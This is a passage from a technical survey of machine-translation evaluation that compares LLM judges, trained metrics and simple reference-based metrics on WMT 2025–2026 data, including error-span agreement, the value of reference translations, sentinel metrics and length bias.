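A score of 77.5 is above "good" on the ESA scale, although the organisers' illustration gave this translation 25%. Very short texts have room for only a few errors, so the sum stays small even when the meaning is lost. The conversion's one safeguard is to give a score of 0 when a single major error covers the whole segment. The same bad translation can therefore get 0 or 77.5, depending on whether the model marks the whole sentence or only the wrong words.

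The choice between major and critical matters just as much, and the prompt does not always make it clear. It defines critical errors as those that "inhibit comprehension" and major errors as those that disrupt the flow but leave the text understandable. The translation "I don't speak Spanish!" is wrong, but it is easy to understand and flows well, so it fits neither definition.

Junczys-Dowmunt shows how unstable the result can be. The source was the headline "Siso's depictions of land, water center new gallery exhibition", about an artist's show, and the German output turned "water center" into "Wasserzentrum", a centre for water. Ten runs of the same prompt gave these scores:

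−50, −11, −6, −6, −11, −6, −6, −55, −6, −11

The two lowest scores come from the two runs in which the model listed critical errors. GEMBA-MQM V2 combines the ten in three steps:

1. It removes scores more than two standard deviations from the mean, which here removes −55.
2. It sorts the rest from best to worst, giving −6 five times, −11 three times, and −50.
3. It takes a weighted average in which the best score has weight 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on.

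The weighted result is −8.5, while a plain average of the nine scores is −12.6. The weighting favours the milder judgements because language models tend to report errors that aren't there. Junczys-Dowmunt did not take only the best score, because a real error may turn up in only some runs.

On the 2024 data the combined score had the highest average agreement with human ratings, 0.728, just ahead of the trained, reference-based MetricX-24 at 0.725. The single runs scored between 0.716 and 0.723, so ten times the computation gave a small gain. The method was much better at ranking segments than at ranking systems. A likely reason is that one segment with a penalty of 50 weighs as much in a system's average as fifty segments with one minor error each.

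Another risk of depending on a commercial model is that it can change while its name stays the same. GPT-4o gave good results in December 2024 but much worse ones in May 2025. Junczys-Dowmunt recovered the original results only by requesting a fixed older version.

### Separate prompts for separate errors

A single prompt gives the model the same text for every kind of error, but different errors need different evidence. FACET, which Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, submitted to the latest evaluation, therefore runs GPT-4.1-mini three times:

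- The accuracy prompt contains the source and the translation of one segment, and asks only about meaning.
- The fluency prompt contains only the translated segment, so that the model can't drift into questions of meaning.
- The consistency prompt contains the whole translated document, and asks whether names and terms stay the same throughout.

Each error gets a severity from 1 to 4. A program merges the three lists and discards consistency errors of severity 1, which are mostly ordinary changes of word ending. The score is the negative sum of the remaining severities. If the remaining errors have severities 2, 1 and 3, the score is −6.

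In the Italian example, the accuracy prompt could return "Spanish" with severity 4 and "I" with severity 3, for a score of −7. The fluency prompt should return no errors, because the output is good English. Neither prompt is likely to catch the exclamation mark, because the fluency prompt doesn't include the source, which ends in a full stop, and the accuracy prompt includes an instruction to ignore punctuation.

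The consistency prompt can find errors that segment-level scorers such as SEGALE miss. A Czech news story was about a workshop that made files, and its German translation called the building a brush factory in the headline and a grinding shop in the text. The consistency prompt caught the mismatch, but the accuracy prompt missed that both names were wrong.

Adding the consistency prompt changed the scores of 10.1% of the items but barely affected the ranking of the systems. Kim and colleagues had no human ratings for the new data, so they could only check whether the rankings looked plausible. Machine translations corrected by people came first, with an average rank of 1.3, while human translations written from scratch had an average rank of 13.3. The corrected texts may be more polished, or the model may give higher scores to translations that stay close to the source.

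### Smaller models, more reasoning and error lists

*CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card can score translations, which would let companies keep confidential texts in-house. It uses three open models with at most about 30 billion parameters. A single prompt asks for a list of errors with suggested corrections, a score from 0 to 100, and a corrected version of the whole text. A program then deletes errors whose quoted words don't occur in the translation, and merges errors that the model listed under several severities. For Czech–German, this removed 50% of the errors from Qwen3-VL-30B, 18% of those from Gemma 3 27B, and 7% of those from Google's larger Gemini 3 Flash.

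On three language pairs from 2025, Qwen and Gemma ranked systems with soft pairwise accuracies of 0.83 and 0.82, close to GEMBA-MQM V2 (0.84) and far above CometKiwi (0.60). Both also scored higher than the agreement between two human annotators (0.71), but this comparison favours the models because the researchers scored them against the average of both annotators, which is less noisy than either one alone. All three open models did worse than the trained scorers at ranking segments.

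Larger models seem to do better when the prompt stays the same. In the 2025 evaluation, which gave 12 general models the same prompt, Cohere's Command A scored 0.81 at ranking systems, while the smaller Command R7B scored 0.57. CompactQE's results suggest that a good prompt and some filtering can close much of this gap, at least when ranking systems.

There is less evidence that longer reasoning helps. Maheswaran and colleagues ran o3 with low and high reasoning effort, and the results differed by at most half a percentage point at both levels. Garland and Berger chose a model without reasoning. Neither test rules out a benefit on difficult texts, and TASER's comparison covers only one model and three language pairs.

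Error lists helped in the one direct comparison among these studies. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score the same Chinese–English translations with the GEMBA prompt and with AutoMQM, a prompt that asks for errors and includes four worked examples. Without references, tau was 0.188 with GEMBA and 0.289 with AutoMQM. Part of the gain may come from the examples, since the GEMBA prompt has none. In 2025, GEMBA-MQM V2, using a small model and error lists, ranked segments better than the larger GPT-4.1 did when asked only for a score, but GPT-4.1 ranked systems better.

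### Whether the marked errors match human ones

An error list can produce a useful score even if it marks the wrong words, because the score depends only on the number and severity of the errors. But an editor needs to know which words are wrong, so Lavie and colleagues compared predicted error spans with human ones character by character, giving half credit for a correct location with the wrong severity.

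Suppose the annotator marks "I", "Spanish" and "!", 9 characters in total. A system that marks only "Spanish" has perfect precision and a recall of 7/9, so its F1 is 0.88. A system that marks the whole 22-character sentence has perfect recall but a precision of 9/22, so its F1 is 0.58. Neither F1 accounts for the severity of the errors.

Besides GemSpanEval, the entries included AutoLQA and AIP. AutoLQA is a GPT-4o-mini model trained on about 100,000 segments. AIP uses OpenAI's reasoning models to copy out the translation with numbered tags around each error. The organisers ran xCOMET as a baseline. The table shows averages over 16 language pairs, except for the second human annotator, who covered only 14.

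| Source of the error spans | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemSpanEval | 27.7 | 10.9 | 13.5 |
| xCOMET (largest model) | 21.0 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| AIP | 9.8 | 20.2 | 11.6 |
| AutoLQA | 15.6 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| Second human annotator | 47.0 | 48.3 | 47.5 |

GemSpanEval and xCOMET received the reference as well as the source, so the reference did not solve the problem. AIP found the most errors but also marked many words that the annotators had not, even though its prompt asked the models to mark only errors they were sure of.

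The human figure averages language pairs with very different agreement. Two annotators agreed at 93% for English–Maasai, where they often marked entire segments as wrong, but only at 12% for English–Japanese and English–Chinese. For those two pairs, a system with an F1 of 10% matches the first annotator nearly as well as the second annotator does. The ranking of the systems also depends on how F1 is averaged. The table pools the characters of all segments in a language pair. When the organisers averaged F1 over segments instead, AIP ranked first among the systems with 30%, compared with 14% for GemSpanEval, while the second human scored 72%.

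Newer models still fall short of human annotators at marking translation errors. Guttmann and colleagues measured an F1 of at most 18% for Gemini 3 Flash and about 10% for the best open models, on language pairs where human annotators reach 30–37%. The open models agreed better with Gemini than with the annotators. For example, Gemma's F1 for Czech–German was 10% against the human marks and 21% against Gemini's. Agreement between two language models is therefore weak evidence that an error is real.

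The 2026 evaluation replaced the character count with a measure that pairs each predicted span with at most one human span, computes the overlap for each pair, and gives minor errors a quarter of the weight of major ones. If "I" and "Spanish" are major errors and the exclamation mark is minor, a system that marks only "Spanish" as major now gets an F1 of 0.62, and one that marks the whole sentence as major gets 0.37. Missing content has no characters to mark, so participants report omissions in a separate field.

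## What a reference translation adds, and when it misleads

A reference-based metric may outperform a reference-free one for reasons other than the reference, because scorers also differ in their networks, training data and prompts. The 2025 evaluation task helps isolate the reference's effect because all its scorers rated the same translations, and a few developers entered the same scorer with and without a reference.

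### The 2025 test set

The translations came from the conference's main translation competition, described in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). The competition evaluated 60 systems. Participants submitted 36 of them, and the other 24 were language models and online translation services. The organisers favoured passages that a program had estimated, from the source text alone, would be hard to translate. The texts were news stories, short stories, social media posts and uncorrected automatic transcripts of videos.

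Lavie and colleagues used the output of about 20 systems for each of 16 language pairs. In thirteen pairs the source is English, and the target languages range from Chinese and Russian to Bhojpuri and Maasai. The others are Czech–German, Czech–Ukrainian and Japanese–Chinese. For every pair except English–Italian and English–Maasai, the scorers received references that professional translators had written from scratch. Annotators used MQM for Japanese–Chinese and English–Korean, and ESA for the rest. They rated only the half of the passages on which the systems' translations differed most from one another, as measured by chrF.

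The task compared 48 scorers: 9 baselines, 27 entries from research teams, and 12 general language models that all received the same prompt without a reference. Three of the entries covered only three language pairs, so the organisers left them out of the averages.

### Results at the two levels

The table gives averages over the 14 pairs with references. The system-level figure is soft pairwise accuracy. The passage-level figure is pairwise accuracy, in which a tie counts as correct if the annotator also gave a tie.

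| Scorer | Uses a reference | System level | Passage level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| Command A | No | 0.812 | 0.382 |
| GEMBA-MQM V2 | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |

YiSi-1 works much like BERTScore but gives rare words more weight, so in "I don't speak Spanish!" the word "Spanish" counts for more than "I".

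Large language models were best at ranking systems, while simple comparisons with a reference were best at ranking translations of the same passage. At the passage level, the organisers used significance tests to rank YiSi-1 first, chrF second and BERTScore third. The margins are small, with YiSi-1 only 0.025 ahead of GEMBA-MQM V2, the best scorer that doesn't use a reference.

Ties explain part of the language models' weakness at the passage level. One control scorer received only the source text, so it gave every translation of a passage the same score and was right only when the annotator also scored two translations equally. It reached 0.193, so the annotator's scores were tied in about 19% of pairs. A scorer that never reported a tie and ordered translations by coin toss would get about 0.40. Claude 4 got 0.352, although it was among the best at ranking systems. It probably gave many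 pairs the same round number and lost credit whenever the annotator preferred one translation.

Averaging hides this problem. Suppose a judge gives system A 85 on ten passages, and gives system B 85 on nine passages and 60 on the tenth. The systems tie on nine passages, but A still leads on average, 85 to 82.5. The same arithmetic implies that YiSi-1, if it never reported a tie, ordered about 69% of the other pairs correctly.

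English–Italian and English–Maasai had no reference translations, so metrics that need one could not be used. GEMBA-MQM V2 was best at ranking systems, scoring 0.764, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.725. At the passage level, MetricX-25 scored 0.514, GEMBA-MQM V2 0.512 and GPT-4.1 0.496. Two language pairs are too few to settle the order of the scorers, but the leading judges worked reasonably well without a reference.

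### Why simple metrics did so well

Trained scorers had beaten simple metrics such as chrF for several years, so the result surprised the organisers. They tested two explanations. Grading the scorers by simple instead of soft pairwise accuracy barely changed the system-level figures. Removing translation systems whose developers had probably tuned them on automatic metrics raised the figures for COMET and related metrics but left those for the simple metrics unchanged at 0.76 to 0.79.

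The organisers also point to the material, which had harder texts, longer passages, more languages, and fewer passages per language pair than before. Longer passages could plausibly help a metric that counts matching words. One harmless synonym removes a fifth of the possible matches in a five-word sentence but only a hundredth in a 100-word passage, so harmless differences in wording matter less in longer passages than consistent differences in quality. Longer passages put trained scorers at a disadvantage, because the ratings from earlier years were for single sentences and the scorers' training data therefore included almost no text of this kind.

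The choice of passages may also have favoured chrF and similar metrics, and the two checks don't rule this out. The organisers had annotators rate passages where chrF found large differences between the translations, to save effort, since rating near-identical translations reveals little. Those passages also give a character-matching metric the most differences to measure.

### The same scorer with and without a reference

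The task included a version of MetricX-25 and of TASER that uses references and a version of each that doesn't. The table also includes COMET-22 and CometKiwi, which are related but not identical. The middle column excludes translation systems that were probably tuned on metrics.

| Scorer | System level | System level, without tuned systems | Passage level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-25 with reference | 0.727 | 0.749 | 0.539 |
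| MetricX-25 without | 0.681 | 0.747 | 0.524 |
| TASER with reference | 0.846 | 0.840 | 0.549 |
| TASER without | 0.833 | 0.836 | 0.499 |
| COMET-22 (with reference) | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi (without) | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |

MetricX-25 gives the cleaner of the two matched comparisons because its versions with and without a reference use the same underlying model and similar training. The reference added 0.046 at the system level and 0.015 at the passage level, but the system-level gain fell to 0.002 when the tuned systems were left out. The reference therefore mainly protected against translations that suited automatic metrics better than human readers. The version without a reference ranked the remaining systems about as well.

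With a reference, TASER gained only 0.013 at the system level but 0.050 at the passage level. The second figure probably overstates the value of the reference. The developers also submitted scores from the reference version for English–Italian and English–Maasai, where it had no reference to use, and it still beat the reference-free version by 0.035 at the passage level and 0.028 at the system level. Some other difference between the two entries, such as prompt wording or random variation between runs, must explain that gap. If it had the same effect in the other 14 language pairs, the reference itself added about 0.015 at the passage level, similar to what it added for MetricX-25. This estimate is rough because it compares averages over different languages.

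COMET-22 beat CometKiwi by 0.183 at the system level, a far bigger gap than in either matched comparison. The two share their training data, but COMET-22 builds on the encoder XLM-RoBERTa and encodes each text separately, while CometKiwi builds on InfoXLM and encodes the source and output together. These differences could account for much of the gap. Leaving out the tuned systems widens it, because COMET-22 then improves more than CometKiwi does.

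A reference can also make a score easier to interpret. Lavie and colleagues tested whether human ratings differed significantly for every pair of translation systems, then fitted a curve that converts the gap between two automatic scores into the probability of a significant human difference. For an 80% probability, TASER needs a gap of 4.2 points with a reference and 5.1 without one. For MetricX-25, the gaps are nearly equal, at 2.3 and 2.4.

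In the same analysis, a gap of 0.87 BLEU points is usually statistically significant, but the gap must reach 3.0 points before human ratings are 80% likely to differ significantly too. A gain of 1.5 points may therefore be a statistically significant improvement in BLEU that human raters wouldn't confirm.

### Catastrophic translations

A reference might help most with the worst output. In the 2025 data, some systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues called a translation catastrophic if the annotator scored it below 10 out of 100. For each scorer and language, they chose the score threshold that best separated these translations from the rest. The table gives the F1 in percent for translation from English.

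| Scorer | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Estonian | Icelandic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER with reference | 77 | 50 | 56 | 21 | 53 | 16 |
| TASER without | 76 | 36 | 23 | 9 | 45 | 12 |
| MetricX-25 with reference | 79 | 47 | 51 | 17 | 44 | 13 |
| MetricX-25 without | 77 | 45 | 51 | 17 | 45 | 13 |
| COMET-22 (with reference) | 79 | 30 | 42 | 18 | 44 | 12 |
| CometKiwi (without) | 84 | 58 | 55 | 14 | 41 | 13 |
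| Claude 4 (without) | 77 | 61 | 73 | 19 | 49 | 16 |
| Second human annotator | 98 | 78 | 86 | 24 | 46 | 13 |

The high figures for Arabic mean little, because about 61% of the translations are catastrophic and a scorer can reach about 76% by flagging every translation. No scorer fell below that level, not even the control that received only the source. All the automatic figures are also somewhat inflated, because the organisers chose each threshold on the same data they used for evaluation.

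In Serbian and Bhojpuri, the reference helped TASER a great deal but made almost no difference to MetricX-25, and COMET-22, which uses one, did no better than CometKiwi. Claude 4 did better than all of them without a reference. Simple metrics did poorly in Serbian, where chrF reached 17% and BLEU 18%. This is odd, because Latin-script Serbian shares almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference. A reference therefore does not reliably guard against output in the wrong language or script, and a separate language check is likely to be simpler and more reliable.

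### When the reference is poor

A metric that counts matching words rewards output that is phrased like the reference, whether or not the phrasing matters. Suppose the reference translation of "Non parliamo italiano" is "Italian isn't a language we speak." The wrong output "Spanish isn't a language we speak." matches on six of its seven words, counting the full stop as a word and treating "We" and "we" as different, while the correct "We don't speak Italian." matches on only three of five. If the reference is instead "We don't speak Italian.", the correct output matches completely and the wrong one matches on two words of seven, so the choice between two correct references reverses the ranking. A reference that contains a mistake does more harm, because an output then gets credit for repeating it.

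*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020), by Markus Freitag and colleagues, found that ordinary references tend to use the stiff, literal language typical of translations. Such references favour literal output, so systems that translate more freely score too low. When linguists paraphrased the references, automatic scores agreed better with human ratings. The organisers of the 2023 metrics task found bad references in some language pairs and tried replacing them with a synthetic reference built from machine translations that annotators had rated. *In the Blind* lists both among earlier studies that give conflicting evidence on how much reference quality matters.

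Lavie and colleagues looked for the effect in the 2025 data. Annotators had rated the human references alongside the machine translations, so the organisers could sort the language pairs by how well the reference did. The reference ranked first alone in five pairs. Four were English into Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese. The findings paper lists the fifth as Japanese–English, which was not part of the task, so this is presumably an error for Japanese–Chinese. The reference did badly in three pairs, placing 9th–11th of 19 for English–Russian, 11th–13th of 19 for English–Chinese, and 9th–12th of 21 for Czech–German.

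For each scorer, the organisers subtracted its average system-level accuracy in the five pairs with good references from its average in the three with poor ones. They list the ten largest losses and the ten largest gains, from which this selection comes:

| Scorer | Uses a reference | Change with poor references |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Yes | −0.163 |
| chrF | Yes | −0.152 |
| BLEU | Yes | −0.151 |
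| BERTScore | Yes | −0.148 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.030 |
| Mistral 7B | No | +0.164 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | +0.199 |
| Command R7B | No | +0.201 |

Scorers that don't use a reference made the ten largest gains, from 0.112 to 0.201. This fits the idea that poor references mislead the metrics that depend on them most. COMET-22, which also uses the source, lost much less. The reference versions of MetricX-25 and TASER are not on the list of losses, so they lost at most 0.03.

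The comparison has a serious weakness, however, because the two groups contain different languages. The pairs with good references include Icelandic, Estonian and Egyptian Arabic, for which language models have relatively little training text, while the pairs with poor references are translations into Russian, Chinese and German, for which they have a great deal. Five of the ten scorers that gained most are language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and models that small are likely to be particularly weak in Icelandic and Estonian. These five would probably have gained even if every reference had been equally good. GPT-4.1 used no reference and still lost 0.030, so the three pairs with poor references must differ from the other five in some way unrelated to references.

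The simple metrics' losses are harder to explain away, because they were about 0.12 larger than GPT-4.1's and these metrics don't depend on a model's command of the target language as a judge does. Some of the loss could still come from the translations themselves. For example, if the systems are closer in quality in Russian, Chinese and German, matching words may not separate them as well. A convincing test would change only the reference and keep the language pair and the translations fixed.

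### References written by machines

When human references are expensive or poor, a language model could write them instead. Cui (2025) tested this for scoring translations. The model first translates the source. A second network then turns this reference and the translation being scored into vectors, and the score is their similarity. For "Non parliamo italiano", the model would write something like "We don't speak Italian.", and the score of "I don't speak Spanish!" would be its similarity to that sentence. Across eight language models and eight language pairs, this method agreed with human ratings better than asking the same models for a number did, and better than earlier reference-free metrics that don't use language models.

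Writing its own reference gives the model no new information about Italian, so the gain probably comes from how the score is calculated. Vector similarity gives finely graded scores, while a model asked for a score tends to repeat the same few values. This would explain why the method helps with single segments, where direct scoring is weakest. But if the model misreads the source in the same way as the system that produced the output, its reference will agree with the wrong translation and give it a high score, a risk that a human reference doesn't carry.

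*In the Blind* describes a much more elaborate attempt to produce references, for the 2026 evaluation, in which ten language pairs had no human reference. Seven models, some using several prompts, translated 3,277 documents, producing up to 26 candidates for each. Three reference-free scorers (MetricX-24, CometKiwi and xCOMET) rated the candidates, and a selection program picked one per document, mainly by its MetricX-24 score. If that score was among the worst 5% for the language pair, GPT-5.5 corrected the translation. The program kept the correction if it scored at least as well as the original, which happened for only 29 documents.

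The team entered the selected translations in the competition as if they came from an ordinary system, so the annotators rated them too. The selected translations scored as well as the strongest systems where the program had kept a candidate from a leading commercial model. Where it had not, they scored up to 17 ESA points lower than the strongest systems, which is about half the distance between "flawed" and "good" on the ESA scale. Open-weight models supplied 55% of the references, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied 44%.

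The simple metrics seemed to fail in 2025 when the reference was worse than the output. In that situation, the best systems lose points wherever they improve on the reference. A reference chosen by MetricX-24 is also the kind of translation that MetricX-24 scores highly, so a system tuned on that metric is likely to resemble the reference and get a high score even from BLEU, which has no such bias of its own.

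### References in the 2026 evaluation

The 2026 task again compares the two kinds of scorer, this time with newer language models. According to WMT, the planned baselines include the metrics BLEU, chrF, BERTScore, YiSi-1 and COMET-22, and the language models Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemma 4, GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen 3.6. Machine Translate lists the findings paper with a subtitle about competitive compact open models, which fits the system rankings that Guttmann and colleagues got from such models.

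The two years are hard to compare directly because the references, the languages and the human protocol all changed at once. Eleven of the 21 language pairs are new, and Garland and Berger note that nobody could predict how contrastive ESA would shift the human scores.

The change in references could favour match-counting metrics for a reason unrelated to translation quality. An editor who corrects a machine translation usually leaves most of it unchanged. If the editor changes 5 words in a passage of 100, the original machine translation matches the finished reference on about 95 of them. An equally good but independent translation from another system may match on only 60. BLEU and chrF would then score the system that supplied the draft far higher, although a reader might see no difference in quality.

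A human translation written from scratch is also no longer clearly a better standard. FACET, the judge from Kim and colleagues, ranked these reference translations 8th for English–Icelandic and 9th for English–Estonian. A year earlier, human annotators had ranked the reference first in both pairs. The translators, texts and competing systems differed between the two years, and FACET may be too harsh on free translations, so the drop doesn't prove that machines now translate better than the human translators.

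The 2026 material allows the test that the 2025 data did not. *In the Blind* also produced machine references for six language pairs that have some form of human reference, and chose those pairs so that researchers could study the effect of reference quality. For these pairs, anyone can score the same translations against each reference separately and compare both results with the same human ratings.

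## What reference-free scorers pick up instead of accuracy

A translation's accuracy depends on how it relates to the source. But a scorer can agree with human ratings without comparing the two texts, by recognising difficult sources or fluent outputs. A scorer that relied on these clues would give a high score to the incorrect translation "I don't speak Spanish!", because the source is easy and the output is good English.

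### Hiding part of the input

Researchers test for shortcuts by removing either the source or the output from the scorer's input. Nobody can judge accuracy from one text alone, so any remaining agreement with human ratings must come from something else.

Scorers built on pretrained multilingual models dominated the 2019 quality estimation task. In *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality* (2020), Sun, Guzmán and Specia found that such scorers still did well when they saw only the source or only the translation. They concluded that these models may capture how complex a source is and how fluent a translation is, but don't model accuracy effectively. They also found two faults in the datasets. Most translations had good ratings, so a scorer that always predicted a good rating would rarely be far off. The data also contained accidental patterns that correlated with the ratings.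 For example, if a certain word occurs mostly in badly translated sentences, a scorer can learn to give a low score whenever it appears.

In 2024 Perrella and colleagues built control scorers called *sentinel metrics*. A sentinel is trained on human ratings like an ordinary scorer, but it takes as input only the source, only the output or only the reference. If a sentinel ranks high in an evaluation, the evaluation is probably rewarding shortcuts. Sapienza NLP's download page for the models, *MT Sentinel Metrics*, gives two example scores from the output-only sentinel. "There's no place like home." gets 0.54, and "Toto, I've a feeling we're not in Kansas anymore." gets 0.30. Neither sentence contains a mistake, and the sentinel has no source to check them against, so the difference can only reflect which kinds of sentence got good ratings in its training data.

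The rank of a scorer that relies on a shortcut depends on how organisers measure agreement with human ratings. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) ranked the scorers from the 2024 evaluation on four measures. The source-only sentinel came 25th on three of them and 13th on the fourth, where its correlation with the human ratings was 0.262. The fourth measure must compare translations of different sources, because this sentinel gives every translation of one source the same score. The output-only sentinel ranged from sixth on one measure to 16th on another.

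In the 2025 evaluation, the output-only sentinel beat CometKiwi, which takes both the source and the translation as input. The table gives Lavie and colleagues' averages for the 14 language pairs with references. As before, the middle column excludes translation systems that were probably tuned on automatic metrics.

| Scorer | What it receives | System level | System level, without tuned systems | Passage level |
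|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only sentinel | Source | 0.509 | 0.495 | 0.193 |
| Output-only sentinel | Output | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi | Source and output | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |
| MetricX-25 without reference | Source and output | 0.681 | 0.747 | 0.524 |
| GEMBA-MQM V2 | Source and output | 0.811 | 0.819 | 0.533 |

The source-only sentinel can't tell translation systems apart, so its score of 0.509 is what a scorer gets with no useful information. CometKiwi is barely above that, and the output-only sentinel isn't far above it. The result is therefore better evidence of CometKiwi's weakness on this test set than of the power of fluency. At the passage level, assuming neither scorer ever reported a tie, the output-only sentinel correctly ordered about 61% of the pairs where the annotator had a preference, and CometKiwi about 60%. The output-only sentinel also led on the two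 language pairs without references, 0.593 to 0.517 at the system level.

Leaving out the tuned systems raised the sentinel's figure by 0.112, a larger increase than for any other scorer. This is probably because tuning on automatic metrics produces text that trained scorers rate highly whether or not it matches the source.

These figures don't prove that CometKiwi ignores the source, because two scorers can reach the same accuracy in different ways. CometKiwi may catch mistranslations but lose that advantage on long passages unlike its training data. A direct test would pair each output with an unrelated source and check whether CometKiwi's score falls. Some of the sentinel's success is legitimate, because annotators rate fluency as well as accuracy. MetricX-25 and GEMBA-MQM V2, among the best reference-free scorers, did much better than the output-only sentinel, though part of their lead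 may come from larger models rather than from using the source.

Adding a reference only partly solves the problem. COMET-22, which uses one, beat the output-only sentinel at both levels. But *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation of 47 metrics by Moghe and colleagues, in which reference-based metrics often failed to use the source and surface similarity to the reference could distort their scores. The paper distinguishes *source access* (the source is merely in the input) from *source grounding* (the score responds to it correctly). The difference matters most when source and reference conflict. If the source means "We don't speak Italian." but the reference wrongly says "We don't speak Spanish.", a grounded scorer still gives the correct translation the better score.

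Some developers now ask for separate scores, as the RATE protocol does with human experts. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model, uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge without references and has it rate adequacy (how well the meaning is preserved) and fluency separately. The judge's impression of fluency could still influence its adequacy rating. A test with mismatched sources would show whether it does.

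### Word overlap in summaries, length in dialogue

Scorers for other kinds of text had the same problem before language models became common judges. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) defines a *spurious correlate* as a property that correlates with human ratings in the usual evaluation data but not in a carefully constructed test set. A scorer relies on such a property if, on the test set, it still correlates with the property but no longer agrees with humans.

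Their first case was faithfulness, meaning that a summary contains only what its article supports. FactCC and DAE are neural networks trained to detect unfaithful summaries. The researchers compared them with *density*, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. Copied text is usually faithful, but density can't separate a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much. Across summaries from 16 systems, FactCC's scores correlated at 0.36 with human ratings and 0.59 with density, while DAE's correlated at 0.38 and 0.76.

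The researchers then checked how often each scorer ranked two systems in the same order as humans did. They repeated the check for *abstractive* systems, which write in their own words, and included only those that humans rated as faithful.

| Scorer | All pairs of systems | Pairs of abstractive, faithful systems |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
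| Adversarially trained scorer | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Over all pairs, both trained scorers look good but do no better than density. Among the abstractive, faithful systems, which were the best of the time, all three do worse than chance. The last row shows the researchers' own scorer. Its encoder feeds two outputs, one predicting faithfulness and the other density. Training pushes the encoder to make the density prediction fail, so the encoder loses information about copying and the faithfulness prediction must rely on other evidence. The scorer's accuracy of 59.2% is still modest, and it is based on few pairs because the abstractive, faithful group contains only some of the 16 systems.

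A dialogue reply can be scored by its length and its *perplexity*, which measures how unexpected the wording is to a language model. Neither measure takes the preceding conversation into account. Yet on one of three datasets, a simple combination of the two agreed with human ratings significantly better than every trained scorer did. On another, the best trained scorer correlated slightly more with reply length (0.506) than with human ratings (0.496).

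Comparing the text with a reference wouldn't have solved either problem. Durmus and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reference-based metrics missed factual errors in summaries and agreed poorly with human ratings of dialogue replies. A question such as "How was your weekend?" has many good answers, and most of them share few words with any one reference.

### Length

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, studied how length affects reference-free translation scores. They define the bias at length l as

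Bias(l) = E[θ̂(x, y)] − θ,

where θ̂(x, y) is the predicted quality of output y for source x, θ is the true quality, and E is the average over pairs of length l. If every text in a group is equally good, the average prediction should be the same at every length.

In their first experiment, the researchers used English documents with translations that professionals had corrected into ten languages. They treated these translations as free of errors. From each document they took the first segment, then the first two, and so on up to five, where a segment is one or two sentences. Each added segment contributes only correct text, so the scores should stay level. Instead, all six scorers gave the five-segment passages lower average scores than the single segments in every language pair. On a common scale from 0 to 100, the drops were:

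- 4.0 to 8.0 points for MetricX-24 and 1.5 to 5.6 for CometKiwi;
- 2.5 to 9.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.4 to 13.5 for Qwen3 8B and 1.8 to 8.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all prompted to list errors;
- 1.7 to 5.3 for a version of Gemini 2.0 trained to list errors.

A minor error lowers the score by 4 points on this scale and a major error by 20, so MetricX-24 in effect penalized one or two minor errors that weren't there. Some of the decline could be legitimate, because even carefully corrected translations may contain occasional flaws, and longer texts have room for more. Zhang and colleagues argue that the drops are too large for this explanation. Their argument is convincing for a drop of 13.5 points but less so for one of 1.5.

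The second experiment kept the source fixed and varied the wording. A language model rephrased each translation five times, and a reference-based version of MetricX filtered out rephrasings that seemed to differ in quality. Two professional annotators per language pair then compared the remaining pairs without knowing which version was meant to be shorter. They rejected 92 of 1,851 pairs, leaving 1,759 pairs of equally good translations. The table shows how often each scorer preferred the shorter one, where 50% means no bias.

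| Scorer | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET (smaller model) | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, listing errors | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, listing errors | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, listing errors | 40.6% | 42.2% |

The trained scorers tend to favour shorter translations, and Gemini tends to favour longer ones. Each figure for the trained scorers is based on roughly 850 to 900 pairs, so chance could move it by about three points. The length bias is therefore clear only for MetricX-24 on translations from English, CometKiwi on translations into English, and Gemini in both directions.

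Zhang and colleagues traced MetricX-24's penalty for long passages to its training data. Annotators are more likely to find at least one error in a longer text, so the data has few long, flawless examples and the model learns to treat length as a sign of errors. In translation from English, the preference for shorter translations rose with model size, from 51.6% for the smallest MetricX-24 model to 53.8% for the middle one and 54.7% for the largest.

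To correct the length bias, the researchers trained a version to predict *error density*, the error penalty divided by the text's length, and multiplied its prediction by the length to get the score. A penalty of 2 in a text of 50 tokens is a density of 0.04, and the same density in 100 tokens gives a penalty of 4. A flawless text has a density of 0 at any length, so the training data no longer link length with errors. The change reduced the bias in passages of more than three segments, and accuracy on the standard tests stayed within 1.5 points of the original.

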